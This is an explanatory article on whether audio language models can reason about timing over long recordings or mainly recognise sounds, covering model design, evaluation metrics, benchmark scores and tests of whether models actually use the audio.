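# Can Audio Language Models Reason Over Long Recordings, or Do They Mainly Recognise Sounds?

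## What audio language models are, and what reasoning over time requires

An audio language model is a language model that takes a recording and a question about it, and answers in text. A single model can transcribe speech, describe street noise and name the instruments in a song, tasks that once required separate systems. These models have become good at identifying the sounds in a short clip. They are much less reliable on questions about time, such as when a sound began, how long it lasted, how often it came back, or whether one event led to another. Researchers disagree about why. A model that answers "the footsteps followed the alarm" may have worked out the order from the recording, or it may have recognised both sounds and given the order in which they usually occur.

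Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, the first survey of the subject, that most methods have been shown to work only on fairly short clips. They call it an open question whether a model can recall and combine events minutes apart.

### Encoder, connector, language model

Most audio language models have the same three parts. An audio encoder, a neural network trained on sound, turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. Each vector, called an audio token, is a list of numbers covering a fraction of a second. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, each token covers about 160 milliseconds (Qwen, 2026). A connector, which some papers call a projector or adaptor, converts the audio tokens into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted tokens and the question,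 and writes the answer one piece at a time.

Write A for the audio, X for the question and y₁, y₂, … for the successive pieces of the answer Y. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the model computes

P(Y | A, X) = ∏ₘ P(yₘ | A, X, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each piece of the answer can depend on the recording, the question and what the model has already written, but the formula doesn't specify how much each of these contributes. A model that ignored the recording, A, and continued the question plausibly would still fit the formula, so careful tests also score models without the audio.

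The parts differ greatly in size. The connector in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) has roughly 18 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is about 0.45% as many as its language model has. Training often begins with the connector alone. In StepFun's *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the first stage uses speech-recognition data and keeps both the encoder and the language model frozen. Transcribing speech requires getting the words in order, but not knowing when each was spoken. Later stages add other kinds of data. Still, the language model already has what it learned from text, including what usually happens in kitchens, while it has to get timing from the audio tokens.

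A sound classifier only assigns labels to a whole clip. It has no such background knowledge and cannot take a question. *Mizar* (2026) turns a classifier into an audio language model. It starts with CED-Small, a network that tags clips with sound labels, and removes the final layer that produces the labels. It uses the rest as the encoder and adds a connector and a small language model. The resulting model has 159 million parameters in total and answers questions about a recording.

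A third kind of system, the sound event detector, identifies what happens in a recording and when, as the tutorial *Sound Event Detection* (Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues, 2021) explains. It marks each class of sound as active or inactive in every short segment of the recording, then joins the active segments to give each event a start and an end. Detectors have traditionally worked from a fixed list of classes, but newer ones accept free text. The system in *COSED* (Schmid, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) scores a recording 25 times a second against any description a user types in. Its output is still a timeline, and it doesn't draw conclusions from the events it finds.

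### Six questions about a kitchen

Suppose someone leaves a phone recording on a kitchen counter for five minutes. The example is invented. Eight events are audible:

| Sound | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Door closes | 0:08 | 0:09 |
| Tap runs | 0:20 | 1:05 |
| Pan sizzles | 1:30 | 3:30 |
| Door closes | 2:10 | 2:11 |
| Smoke alarm beeps | 3:05 | 3:25 |
| Quick footsteps | 3:09 | 3:14 |
| Window slides open | 3:16 | 3:18 |
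| Door closes | 4:30 | 4:31 |

A classifier can identify which sounds occur in a recording. Shuffling ten-second pieces of the recording would not change the answer, so a correct answer does not show that a model can reason over time.

To tell whether the tap or the alarm came first, the model needs a rough position for each sound, because a list of the sounds would be the same either way. One second of running water is enough to recognise the tap, but neither that nor a rough position is enough to work out that it ran for 45 seconds. For that, the model must find where the sound starts and ends and know how much time a stretch of audio tokens covers.

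To count how often the door closed, the model has to keep apart three events with the same name and carry a tally across more than four minutes, without adding the window as a fourth. To say when the alarm began, it has to give a time measured from the start of the file, 3:05, and not from another sound.

The last question is whether the alarm explains the footsteps. Answering it requires combining several facts from the timeline: the footsteps start four seconds after the alarm, a window opens two seconds after they stop, and the alarm goes quiet soon after that. It also requires knowledge of what people do when a smoke alarm goes off, and consideration of other explanations, such as the pan. "Probably yes" is a good answer, but a model that had detected only the labels "alarm" and "footsteps" would give it too. If the footsteps instead began at 2:55, ten seconds before the alarm, the labels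 would be unchanged, so that model would still answer "probably yes", which would be wrong.

*From Sounds to Scenes* (2026) includes a question about which sound interrupts a tranquil cooking scene. A model chose the beep of a smoke detector from four options and gave reasons for its choice, but the audio contained no such sound.

### Four abilities under one name

Papers use "temporal reasoning" for all of the questions above except the one about which sounds occur. The term covers at least four abilities. The first is perceiving order and duration, such as hearing that the tap came before the alarm and ran for longer. The second is assigning times to events. This includes temporal grounding, which means finding the span that matches a description, and dense audio captioning, which means describing every event with its start and end times. The third is keeping track of what happens over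 a long span, as with the door. The fourth is drawing inferences from several events, as with the alarm and the footsteps.

There is decent evidence that the models represent order and clock time separately. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) studied three open models and found that the internal representation of an event's name carries a coarse position, from early to late in the recording. Pushing that representation towards "early" or "late" flipped 71 to 84% of the before-or-after judgements that had originally gone against the push, depending on the model. The same push did not reliably move the start times the models gave in seconds. The scenes were simple, with little overlap between sounds, so the separation may be less clear in a recording of a noisy kitchen.

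Questions about duration are harder to classify. *Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni, an open model, improved from 57.8% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions about time when it could consult a separate tool for locating sounds. Accuracy rose by 32 percentage points on duration and 29 on onsets and offsets, but only a little on ordering and counting. This suggests that answering "how long did the tap run?" is more like reading a clock than judging order. A comparison such as "did the tap run longer than the alarm beeped?" may well be different, since it doesn't require an answer in seconds.

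Ordering gained little because the model was already fairly good at it. Counting had another problem, which was that the tool sometimes merged two events or broke one into pieces. The Indian Institute of Science's *Can Audio–Language Models Reason Over Time?* summarises results from an older test of three earlier open models on 600 questions. There too, ordering was relatively easy, while duration and counting were hard.

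Unlike the other three abilities, inference is still needed once a model has a perfect timeline. Guo and colleagues define reasoning as a sequence of intermediate steps between the input and the answer. That is a reasonable way to sort models, but a model can write out steps for a question that needed none, and the question about the footsteps requires inference whether or not the model writes out any steps.

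### How the scores work

The most common measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With four options, blind guessing gets 25%, the chance level. *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* (Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on which of four sounds started earliest, ended latest or lasted longest. Three of the models scored between 50 and 60%. If a model guesses blindly on every question it can't answer, a score of 60% means it can answer only about 47% of the questions, since (60 − 25) / 75 ≈ 0.47. The fourth model, Qwen2-Audio, got the same score with sound as with silence on all three tasks, to two decimal places, which may point to a fault in the set-up rather than in the model.

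Questions that ask for a time need a different measure, mean absolute error, which is the average distance in seconds between the answer and the correct time. Suppose a model puts the start of the tap at 0:18, the alarm at 3:11 and the footsteps at 3:10. It is off by 2, 6 and 1 seconds, so the mean absolute error is 3 seconds. Whether that is good depends on the recording's length. Primus and Widmer measured errors of 2.0 to 6.5 seconds on recordings of only 15 to 30 seconds, where an error of 6 seconds can put a sound in the wrong half.

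For whole spans, researchers use intersection over union (IoU), which is the time two spans share divided by the total time they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. If the model puts the tap at 0:30 to 1:20 when it ran from 0:20 to 1:05, the spans share 35 seconds and together cover 60, so the IoU is 0.58. Shao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Time*, score answers at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so this one would pass the first two and fail the third. The average IoU between their human annotators was 0.897, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

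The same timing error lowers IoU more for short sounds. If the predicted span starts and ends ten seconds late, IoU is 0.33 for the alarm but zero for the window, which takes two seconds to open.

Event F1 is stricter still. It compares the list of reported events with the true list. An event counts as a match if its label is right and its times fall within a tolerance. *Improving sound event detection metrics* (2020) gives the tolerances from DCASE, the field's public challenge, as 200 milliseconds for the start and, for the end, the larger of 200 milliseconds and 20% of the event's length. Suppose a model reports ten events in the kitchen and six of them match. Its precision, the share of reported events that are right, is 0.6. Its recall, the share of the eight real events that it found, is 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), which is 0.67. A tap reported one second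 late counts as both a wrong report and a missed event, so a model can describe the kitchen well and still get a very low F1.

### Three rival answers

One view is that the models name sounds and guess the rest. Guo and colleagues describe a habit of this kind, in which a model reasons from something like a text caption of the recording and neglects the sound itself. If this view is right, moving the footsteps ahead of the alarm should not change the answer. In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, models scored 50 to 60%, but fell to roughly chance when silence replaced the recording. This shows that their answers depended on the sound, but not whether they depended on its timing. When a clip held too few events to fill four answer options, the researchers added sounds from other categories, and a model that can only name sounds could rule those out and guess among the rest.

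The opposite view is that the language model reasons well enough but works from poor evidence, either because detail is lost before it reaches the model or because it fades as the model writes more. If so, giving the model a correct written timeline of the kitchen should correct most of its wrong answers. Attempts to sort errors by cause have given different results. In *STAR-Bench* (2025), fine-grained perception accounted for 84% of the errors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *CMDAR* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese-language scenes, reasoning accounted for 87% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the models and questions differ and, in *CMDAR*, another AI model sorted the errors.

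Besides making errors in hearing and reasoning, a model can register when a sound occurs but fail to carry that timing into its answer. *When Sounds Turn Heads* (Woo, Jeong and Chung, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that govern which parts of the input a model draws on at each step. In home recordings, a few selected heads located the sound in question while the written answer missed it almost completely. This happened in 16 to 35% of the cases where the sound was present and the model gave a time span, compared with 10 to 20% for similar heads picked at random.

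Finally, the weakness may belong to particular designs, in which case training and engineering will remove it and results from older models will be a poor guide to new ones. The Qwen team inserts written timestamps into the audio sequence and reports that its model accepts more than ten hours of sound, though this does not show that the model can time events within a recording that long. Shao and colleagues built a training set of 1,200 hours of long recordings with timed annotations. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) describes a model with a special component for representing time, meant mainly to help with long audio. Of the three models Primus and Widmer tested, this one had the largest error, 6.5 seconds against about 2 for the others. More than half of the start times it gave were exactly zero.

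## How well the models recognise sounds

Audio language models are good at naming everyday sounds, particularly when a question comes with a short list of possible answers. Researchers used to measure this with labelled clips. Most now use multiple-choice questions, and the best models answer about four in five correctly. These questions also test other abilities, so a high score only partly measures recognition.

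### Picking a label

Researchers have long used three collections to test sound-event classification, the labelling of whole clips. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, such as dog barks and chainsaws. AudioSet has about two million ten-second clips from YouTube and 527 labels, and a clip can have several labels. VocalSound covers six noises people make without words, including coughs and laughter.

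Models can now identify nearly all the sounds in ESC-50. BEATs, a specialised classifier that Microsoft researchers published in 2022, scored 98.1% after training on other clips from the same collection. Human listeners scored about 81% when ESC-50 first appeared. Classifiers that haven't trained on ESC-50 do worse, but CLAP, a 2022 model that matches sounds to written descriptions, still reached about 83%.

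AudioSet looks much harder, partly because of how its score works. The usual measure, mean average precision, is how well a classifier ranks clips that contain a given sound above clips that don't, averaged over all labels. BEATs, trained on AudioSet, reached 0.506 at its best. Because the score measures ranking, this doesn't mean that BEATs got half the clips wrong. Many labels are rare, which can lower the score, and a classifier can also lose points for detecting a sound that is in the clip but that the human annotators missed.

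Audio language models can also classify sounds. Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba released in 2024, scored about 94% on VocalSound, where the task is to choose one of six labels for each clip. Alibaba did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it included some of the test clips. Answering varied questions about a clip is evidently much harder, since Qwen2-Audio got barely half the questions right that same year on a new test called MMAU.

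Developers now use the three older collections less often. VocalSound is one of about twenty test sets in *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), and Qwen's two 2026 reports on its Omni models include none of the three in their audio evaluations.

### Four sets of questions

*MMAU* (2024) introduced what is now the most widely used question set. Of its 27 tasks, 11 involve extracting information from the clip and 16 involve reasoning about it. Three more sets followed within a year:

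| Set | Published | Questions | Clip length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | October 2024 | 10,000 | about 10 seconds | Sound, music and speech; 27 tasks |
| MMAR | May 2025 | 1,000 | about 20 seconds | Sound, music and speech, alone or mixed; four layers |
| MMSU | June 2025 | 5,000 | about 7 seconds | Speech only; 47 tasks |
| MMAU-Pro | August 2025 | 5,305 | up to 10 minutes | All three, plus spatial audio and several clips at once; 49 skills |

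MMAR takes its clips from internet videos. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) lists MMAR's four layers as signal, perception, semantic and cultural. For the invented kitchen recording, a signal question might be "Is the sound distorted?" and a perception question might be "How many times did the door close?" A semantic question might be "Why did someone hurry to the window?" If a radio were playing, a cultural question might be "What tradition does the music belong to?"

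MMSU tests models on what people say and how they say it, with tasks on phonetics, the rhythm and melody of speech, grammar, meaning, and cues such as the speaker's emotion. A model given only a perfect transcript would miss much of this.

*MMAU-Pro* (2025) was designed to be broader than earlier benchmarks, which used single short clips. Some of its questions are open-ended rather than multiple-choice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.2% on it when the benchmark was released.

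### From half right to four in five

*MMAU* tested 18 models in 2024. The best was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 52.97%, just ahead of Qwen2-Audio with 52.50%. Eighteen months later, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 82.2%. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the rise from 52.97% to 82.2% means that the share of questions it can answer without guessing rose from about 37% to about 76%.

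Scores on MMAR and MMSU rose even faster, and the best on both passed 80% within a year of publication. MMAR scores started higher, though, with OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio getting 63.5% in the early tests.

The newest results come from Qwen-Audio-Jev, which Alibaba's Qwen audio team released on 30 November 2026. Its larger version, Base, scored 79.23% on the full MMAU set and 82.38% on MMSU, according to 网易's *最小0.8B，千问音频决策新模型开源，判断说话人、方言识别很丝滑* (2026). The other figures below, including those for competitors' models, all come from the Qwen team and its later report, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026).

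| Model | Results published | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | April 2026 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | April 2026 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | September 2026 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | September 2026 | 76.9 | 78.5 | 83.3 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite (ByteDance) | September 2026 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | September 2026 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
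| Qwen-Audio-Jev Base | November 2026 | 79.2 | – | 82.4 |

MMAR has only 1,000 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Small differences in this table are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, and the Qwen and Seed models are too close to rank on MMAR.

Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. The *MMAU* team revised about 25% of the questions and answers and about 5% of the audio in May 2025, so the 2024 scores are for a somewhat different test. The test also has two versions, a sample of 1,000 questions called test-mini and a main set of 9,000. All eight models whose results are quoted here from *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) score lower on the main set, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The sample may be easier, and developers can also tune their models on it. *Mizar* reports using it to choose settings before testing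 on the main set. Qwen's tables give one MMAU figure without naming the version, so Jev's 79.2 may be closer to the top than it looks.

Scores have been flat since April, possibly because the later entries are mostly smaller, cheaper models. Some of the remaining questions may also have wrong or ambiguous answers, which is plausible for a test that needed so much revision and could also explain the flat scores. If so, the highest score a model can realistically reach is well below 100%, and a model at 82% may have much less than 18 points left to gain.

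Freely downloadable (open) models score somewhat lower. *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) reports an average of 71.08% across all four sets for its best model, the highest among the open models in its comparison. That average includes the harder MMAU-Pro, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

Several prominent models are missing. Google released Gemini 4 Live in early December 2026, and GadgetBond's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) describes faster audio, better reasoning and translation across more than 70 languages. But the newest Gemini model with published scores on these question sets appears to be 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 are missing because, according to the Chinese technology outlet 差评's *为什么说Gemini才是目前最被低估的真神？* (2026), they pass sound to other tools instead of taking it in themselves.

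### How much of the score is recognition

*MMAU* describes its questions as demanding complex, deliberate reasoning. Qwen-Audio-Jev's result casts some doubt on that description, because the model comes within three points of the best score in the table without writing out any reasoning. It takes a recording, a question and a fixed set of answers, and computes a probability for each answer in a single pass.

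Most of the questions may be easy once a model has recognised the sounds. If a clip contains a kettle and a tap, and only one of the four options is a kitchen, the model has little left to work out. Jev's score doesn't prove this, because a large network can draw some inferences in a single pass, and the language model in Jev's Base version is large. It has about 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, according to 凤凰网's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-Jev模型* (2026).

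Two other results suggest the same. *Mizar*'s 159-million-parameter model, built from a sound classifier, does better on MMAU than several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. *FireRedAudio* (2026) reports that StepFun's Step-Audio-R1.1, which is designed to reason before answering, scores 77.7% on test-mini, while the company's earlier Step-Audio 2 scores 78.0%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size or reasoning, because the models also differ in training. Still, if MMAU mainly measured reasoning, one would expect the reasoning model to do better and the small model to do worse.

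MMSU may be a better test of reasoning, or at least a more informative one, because researchers can report its perception and reasoning scores separately. But even its reasoning questions seem to leave models little room to improve. Only four months after MMSU came out, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported near-human results on these questions in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*. They rewarded their model for the quality of its reasoning as well as for right answers, and its perception improved too, which makes it harder to treat perception and reasoning as separate abilities.

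### Naming and timing in the same models

The cleanest way to compare recognition with timing would be to ask each model, about the same clips, which sounds occur and when. The usual score tables for MMAU and MMAR don't allow this because they group results by sound, music and speech, so a question about what made a noise counts towards the same average as a question about which noise came first.

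*Qwen3.8-Omni* reports scores for the same models on both the question sets and SpotSoundBench, a test of temporal grounding that uses different clips. On SpotSoundBench, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 67.2, Seed 2.0 Lite 59.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash 39.7 and Muse Spark 1.2 16.9.

These numbers are all lower than the same models' MMAU scores, but the two aren't directly comparable, because blind guessing gets 25% on a four-option question and close to nothing when the model has to find a time span. It is more useful to compare the models with each other. Seed 2.0 Lite and Gemini 3.8 Flash are only 0.3 points apart on MMAU but 20 points apart on grounding, and Gemini 3.8 Flash even has the best MMSU score in the table. The two abilities seem somewhat related, since Muse Spark is last on both and the Qwen models lead on both. But a model can score well on recognising and interpreting short clips and still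 be bad at timing.

The Earth Species Project, a non-profit that studies animal communication, built BEANS-Next, a benchmark that tests recognition of animal sounds alongside other skills. Its four tiers cover acoustic perception, recognition of biological categories such as species, scene understanding, and learning from examples given with the question. In the project's *Broadening Audio-Language Capabilities for Bioacoustics* (2026), existing models for animal sound were competitive on the familiar recognition tasks but struggled with many of the others.

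The organisation attributes this largely to training data. Existing training sets concentrate on naming species and types of call. Much of the other information about the recordings is in field notes and other unstructured formats, which take a lot of work to turn into training examples. The researchers used language models to turn such notes into questions and answers. They also combined existing animal sounds into synthetic recordings, with an exact timestamp for each event, to train detection, counting and temporal reasoning. Both went into a larger collection of 44 million pairs of audio and text. Further training on this collection improved the organisation's own model on all four tiers. However, the researchers trained a separate version for each tier, so the result doesn't show that one model can have all the abilities at once.

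Jev's output also depends on the task a developer chooses. It can pick from a list, judge whether a statement is true or give a rating, but none of these tasks produces the time at which an alarm began. However, its smaller version, Tiny, updates a judgement every 160 milliseconds, so its successive judgements form a timeline for one kind of sound. In meeting recordings from the AISHELL-4 collection, Tiny is right 92.03% of the time about whether anyone is speaking.

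### Where recognition still fails

Music is harder than everyday sound for most models. Step-Audio 2 scored 84.0% on the sound questions in test-mini and 73.6% on the music questions, according to *Covo-Audio Technical Report*. On MMAR, Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-Omni scored 58.8% for sound and 40.8% for music. Many people would also struggle with the music questions, which often require trained listening.

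Overlapping sounds are a bigger problem than the MMAR scores suggest. *AudioRSI* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Audio scored higher on MMAR clips that mix sound, music and speech (75.0%) than on clips with sound alone (53.9%). But the mixed category seems to have only about 24 questions, since every score in it is a multiple of one twenty-fourth. Speech may also reveal the answer in many of these clips, so that the model never has to separate the other sounds.

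Meetings are a harder test because people talk over each other and the model must tell the voices apart. The Qwen team used AliMeeting, a set of recorded Mandarin meetings, and counted a word as correct only if the model attributed it to the right speaker. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the best MMSU score, had an error rate of 53.1%. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had an error rate of 89.6%, compared with only 4.8% on another set of meeting recordings where only the words were scored. Within five months, its successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, cut the AliMeeting error rate to 17.2%. Some of that improvement may come from learning the required output format, but it also suggests that the basic design doesn't prevent a model from separating voices.

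Rare sounds are difficult for another reason: a model may detect the features of an unfamiliar call but have no words for them. In one BEANS-Next task, the model must match an animal's call to a description from a researcher's field notes. Accuracy rose from 28.7% to 97.9% after the further training. This jump suggests that the model could already detect the relevant features before that training, but it could also mean that the training and test descriptions were similar enough to give away the answer. The same training also improved estimates of a call's pitch for species held out of training, which is better evidence that the model learned something general.

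Most of the scores above come from tests that supply a list of possible answers, which real recordings don't have. In an informal trial, 差评 played familiar sound effects from the video game *Minecraft* to two models without giving them options. Qwen 3.8 Omni identified essentially none. Seed 2.1 Lite identified a burp and some kind of mechanism, but did not identify the sounds as coming from a game. One clip and two models are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the trial shows that a model from a family that scores around 80% on multiple-choice questions can fail when it has to name the sounds itself.

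Faint sounds have had the least attention. None of the usual categories in MMAU, MMAR or MMSU separates loud targets from quiet ones, so their scores don't measure how quickly recognition declines as a sound fades into the background. A direct test would mix the same smoke alarm into the sizzling of a pan at lower and lower volumes, and include some versions with no alarm. The versions without an alarm would show whether a model still reports one because alarms are common in kitchens.

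## How a test can show that a model used the audio

A model can answer a question about a recording correctly without using the recording. Sometimes the question's wording reveals the answer. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an MMAU question that asks for the source of "the moo sound". A language model can identify the source as a cow without any audio.

A model can also use common sense and the answer options to answer a question without the audio. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only language model, which instrument starts a piece of music. The options were a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. The model ruled out the tune because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that guitars often open folk, rock and pop songs, and correctly chose the guitar. With speech, the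 words alone may contain the answer, so a model can ignore the speaker's tone, the pauses and any background sounds.

To find out what a model used, researchers keep the question the same and change the input that comes with it. They can remove the recording, replace it with silence, a transcript or a caption, or keep it and add text that contradicts it.

### Leaving the sound out

The simplest control gives the model only the question and its options. If the score barely drops, the test doesn't need the recording. Foo and colleagues tried this with eight open models. They also tested the language models from which developers had built them, as they were before any audio training. The averages, in per cent, were:

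| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the recording | 68.6 | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| Question only | 44.6 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| Original language model, question only | 37.4 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 |

When given no sound, the models did better than the language models inside them had done before audio training. Audio training apparently also teaches a model which answers to questions about sounds are likely.

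Foo and colleagues found that models keep 60 to 72% of their score without audio. This somewhat overstates the problem, because random guessing alone would keep 36% of the MMAU score. Counting only points above chance, the models still kept a substantial share of their score, about 45% on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 27B scored 48.3% on MMAU without audio, and recommends comparing audio models with text-only scores instead of chance.

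A low question-only score can also mislead if the model refuses to answer. In *ESCUCHA* (2026), a test of spoken Spanish, two Gemma 4 models given no audio scored close to the chance level of 23%. One refused 53% of the questions and the other 32%, and each refusal counted as wrong. Zang and colleagues had the same problem and changed their prompt to require a guess.

### Why silence is a different control

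Some researchers play the model silence instead of leaving the audio out. The model then gets the kind of input it trained on, so a missing file can't explain a drop in its score. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 30 seconds of silence with each question in MMAU's test-mini sample, and they still averaged 49.8%. They did best on questions about everyday sounds (54.8%) and worst on speech (42.7%), probably because it is easier to guess what makes a noise than what someone said. Questions about when sounds start seem harder to guess without the audio, since the models of Kulkarni and colleagues scored roughly at chance when given silence.

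But silence can change a model's answers. *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) added five seconds of silence to written maths and science questions that needed no audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on the maths questions stayed at 79.15%, yet about 10% of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The average score under silence may therefore be reliable even if the result for a single question is not. Foo and colleagues left the audio out for this reason.

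A third option is to replace the audio with noise. *Music I Care About* (2026) tested music questions with noise and with no audio, and scores stayed above chance in both cases.

### What a score of 60% means

Suppose a model scores 60% on 100 questions with four options each. Without its lucky guesses, it knows about 47 of the answers.

Now suppose the same model scores 40% on the questions alone. By the same arithmetic, it can work out 20 answers from the text and gets another 20 by luck. The recording therefore supplies about 27 answers, a third of the 80 that the model can't work out from the text. The scores give the same fraction directly: (60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 1/3. The model seems to understand the audio well enough to answer nearly half the test when its score is compared with chance, but the comparison with its question-only score shows that it needs the audio for only about a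 quarter.

*ESCUCHA* reports a real case with almost the same numbers. A small language model scored 41% on the questions alone and 60% with a transcript from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The language model never received the sound, so the extra 19 points came from the words. Only one of the audio models in the comparison scored higher than the language model with the transcript.

The difference between two scores also shows only the net change. In Foo and colleagues' tests on MMAU, adding the sound changed 29.1% of answers from wrong to right. The average score rose by only 24 points, so adding the sound must also have changed about 5% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably luck, but a model that gains on some questions and loses on others may have problems that the total scores don't show.

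How much a score drops without the audio depends on the model as well as the test. On the medical recordings in *MedMosaic* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% with audio and 38.1% without. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 24.1% with audio and 21.0% without, so the same recordings helped it very little.

### Using a recording is not the same as using all of it

Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and gave the model one piece at a time. For 96 to 97% of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, at least one piece was enough for a correct answer.

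That figure is probably too high, because a model gets several tries at each question. Blind guessing among four options finds the right one 44% of the time in two tries and 76% in five. The average score on half-clips is a safer measure. On MMAU, the average fell from 72.8% with full clips to 68.3% with half-clips for everyday sounds, and from 67.2% to 57.5% for speech. Since models score nearly as well on everyday sounds with half the clip, a high MMAU score is weak evidence that a model can connect distant moments.

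### Speech models and transcripts

For speech, the natural comparison is a cascade, which transcribes the recording and gives the transcript to a language model. If the cascade does as well as the audio model, the questions can be answered from the words alone. But the two systems often contain different language models, and one may be better at answering questions.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, removed this difference by pairing Whisper with the same language model that each open speech model uses. He predicted that the two systems would give the same answers whenever the transcript contains everything relevant. In the notation of information theory, the condition is

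I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

where A is the audio, Y the correct answer and T the transcript. Once someone has the transcript, in other words, the audio tells them almost nothing more about the answer.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, was compared with a matched cascade, which gives a transcript to the same language model. Kappa was 0.93 for sorting news items by topic and 0.78 for common-sense questions. On the common-sense questions, it fell to 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model. When Ultravox and the matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these cases the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model.

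Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 on the same kinds of task. The hypothesis therefore describes some designs much better than others.

Billa then looked for the transcript inside the models. He took the hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, and converted them into words as if each layer were the last. In Ultravox, almost none of these words matched the transcript in the early layers, but 34% matched in the final layer. He gave this partial text to a separate copy of Llama. The copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (0.94) on news topics. Agreement fell to 0.14 on whether a film review was positive, perhaps because a few keywords are enough to identify a topic, while losing a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

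Billa tested whether the models depend on this text by erasing the directions in their hidden states that predict the words. Accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on every task in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Erasing an equal number of random directions only lowered Ultravox's score on news topics from 82.9% to 78.9%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The film reviews have only two possible answers, so a model that had lost the transcript should still get about half right by guessing. A score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. Billa also applied the erasure while the model was writing, which may have damaged its ability to produce words as well as its memory of what the speaker said. The matching errors are better evidence for the hypothesis.

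Both models also kept information about pitch and loudness through to the final layers. Erasing this information lowered Ultravox's score by only 3.1 points on recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, which suggests that the model makes little use of it.

### Noise and the limits of the comparison

In Billa's most quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B by 2 points on clean recordings of film reviews, but trailed it by 5.6 points when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. The two systems use different language models, which may account for part of the difference.

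Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, which compared Qwen2.5-Omni with cascades of Whisper and Qwen2.5 models of the same size, using the same written training examples for both. The task was to turn voice commands into instructions for a device. On one set of smart-home commands, the larger speech model and its cascade scored almost the same on clean recordings. With chatter as loud as the speaker, the speech model scored 55.3% and the cascade 44.8%. The speech models were less consistent on details, such as which kind of music someone had asked for. Noise evidently doesn't favour either design in general.

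A good score on questions about what people said is no evidence that a model uses anything except the words. To show that it does, a test has to ask about something the transcript lacks. On sarcasm in television dialogue, Gemini scored 68.1% and the same cascade scored 60.0%, so tone may have helped Gemini. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) uses a stricter design, with two deliveries of the same words that call for different responses. A system that has only the transcript can't tell them apart. A test can also ask about timing, because a plain transcript leaves out pauses and interruptions, although a transcript with a time for every word would restore some of them.

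The hypothesis need not hold for other sounds. People largely agree on which words a speaker said, but there is no standard way to write down the sound of a sizzling pan or a closing door. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) points out that AQUA-Bench, a test that uses animal sounds, musical instruments and wordless human noises, has no transcript for a cascade to reason over. The usual substitute is a caption, which *STAR-Bench* uses as a control for questions about timing. But whoever writes the caption decides what to leave out, so a poor score may only show that the caption lacked detail.

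### When the text contradicts the sound

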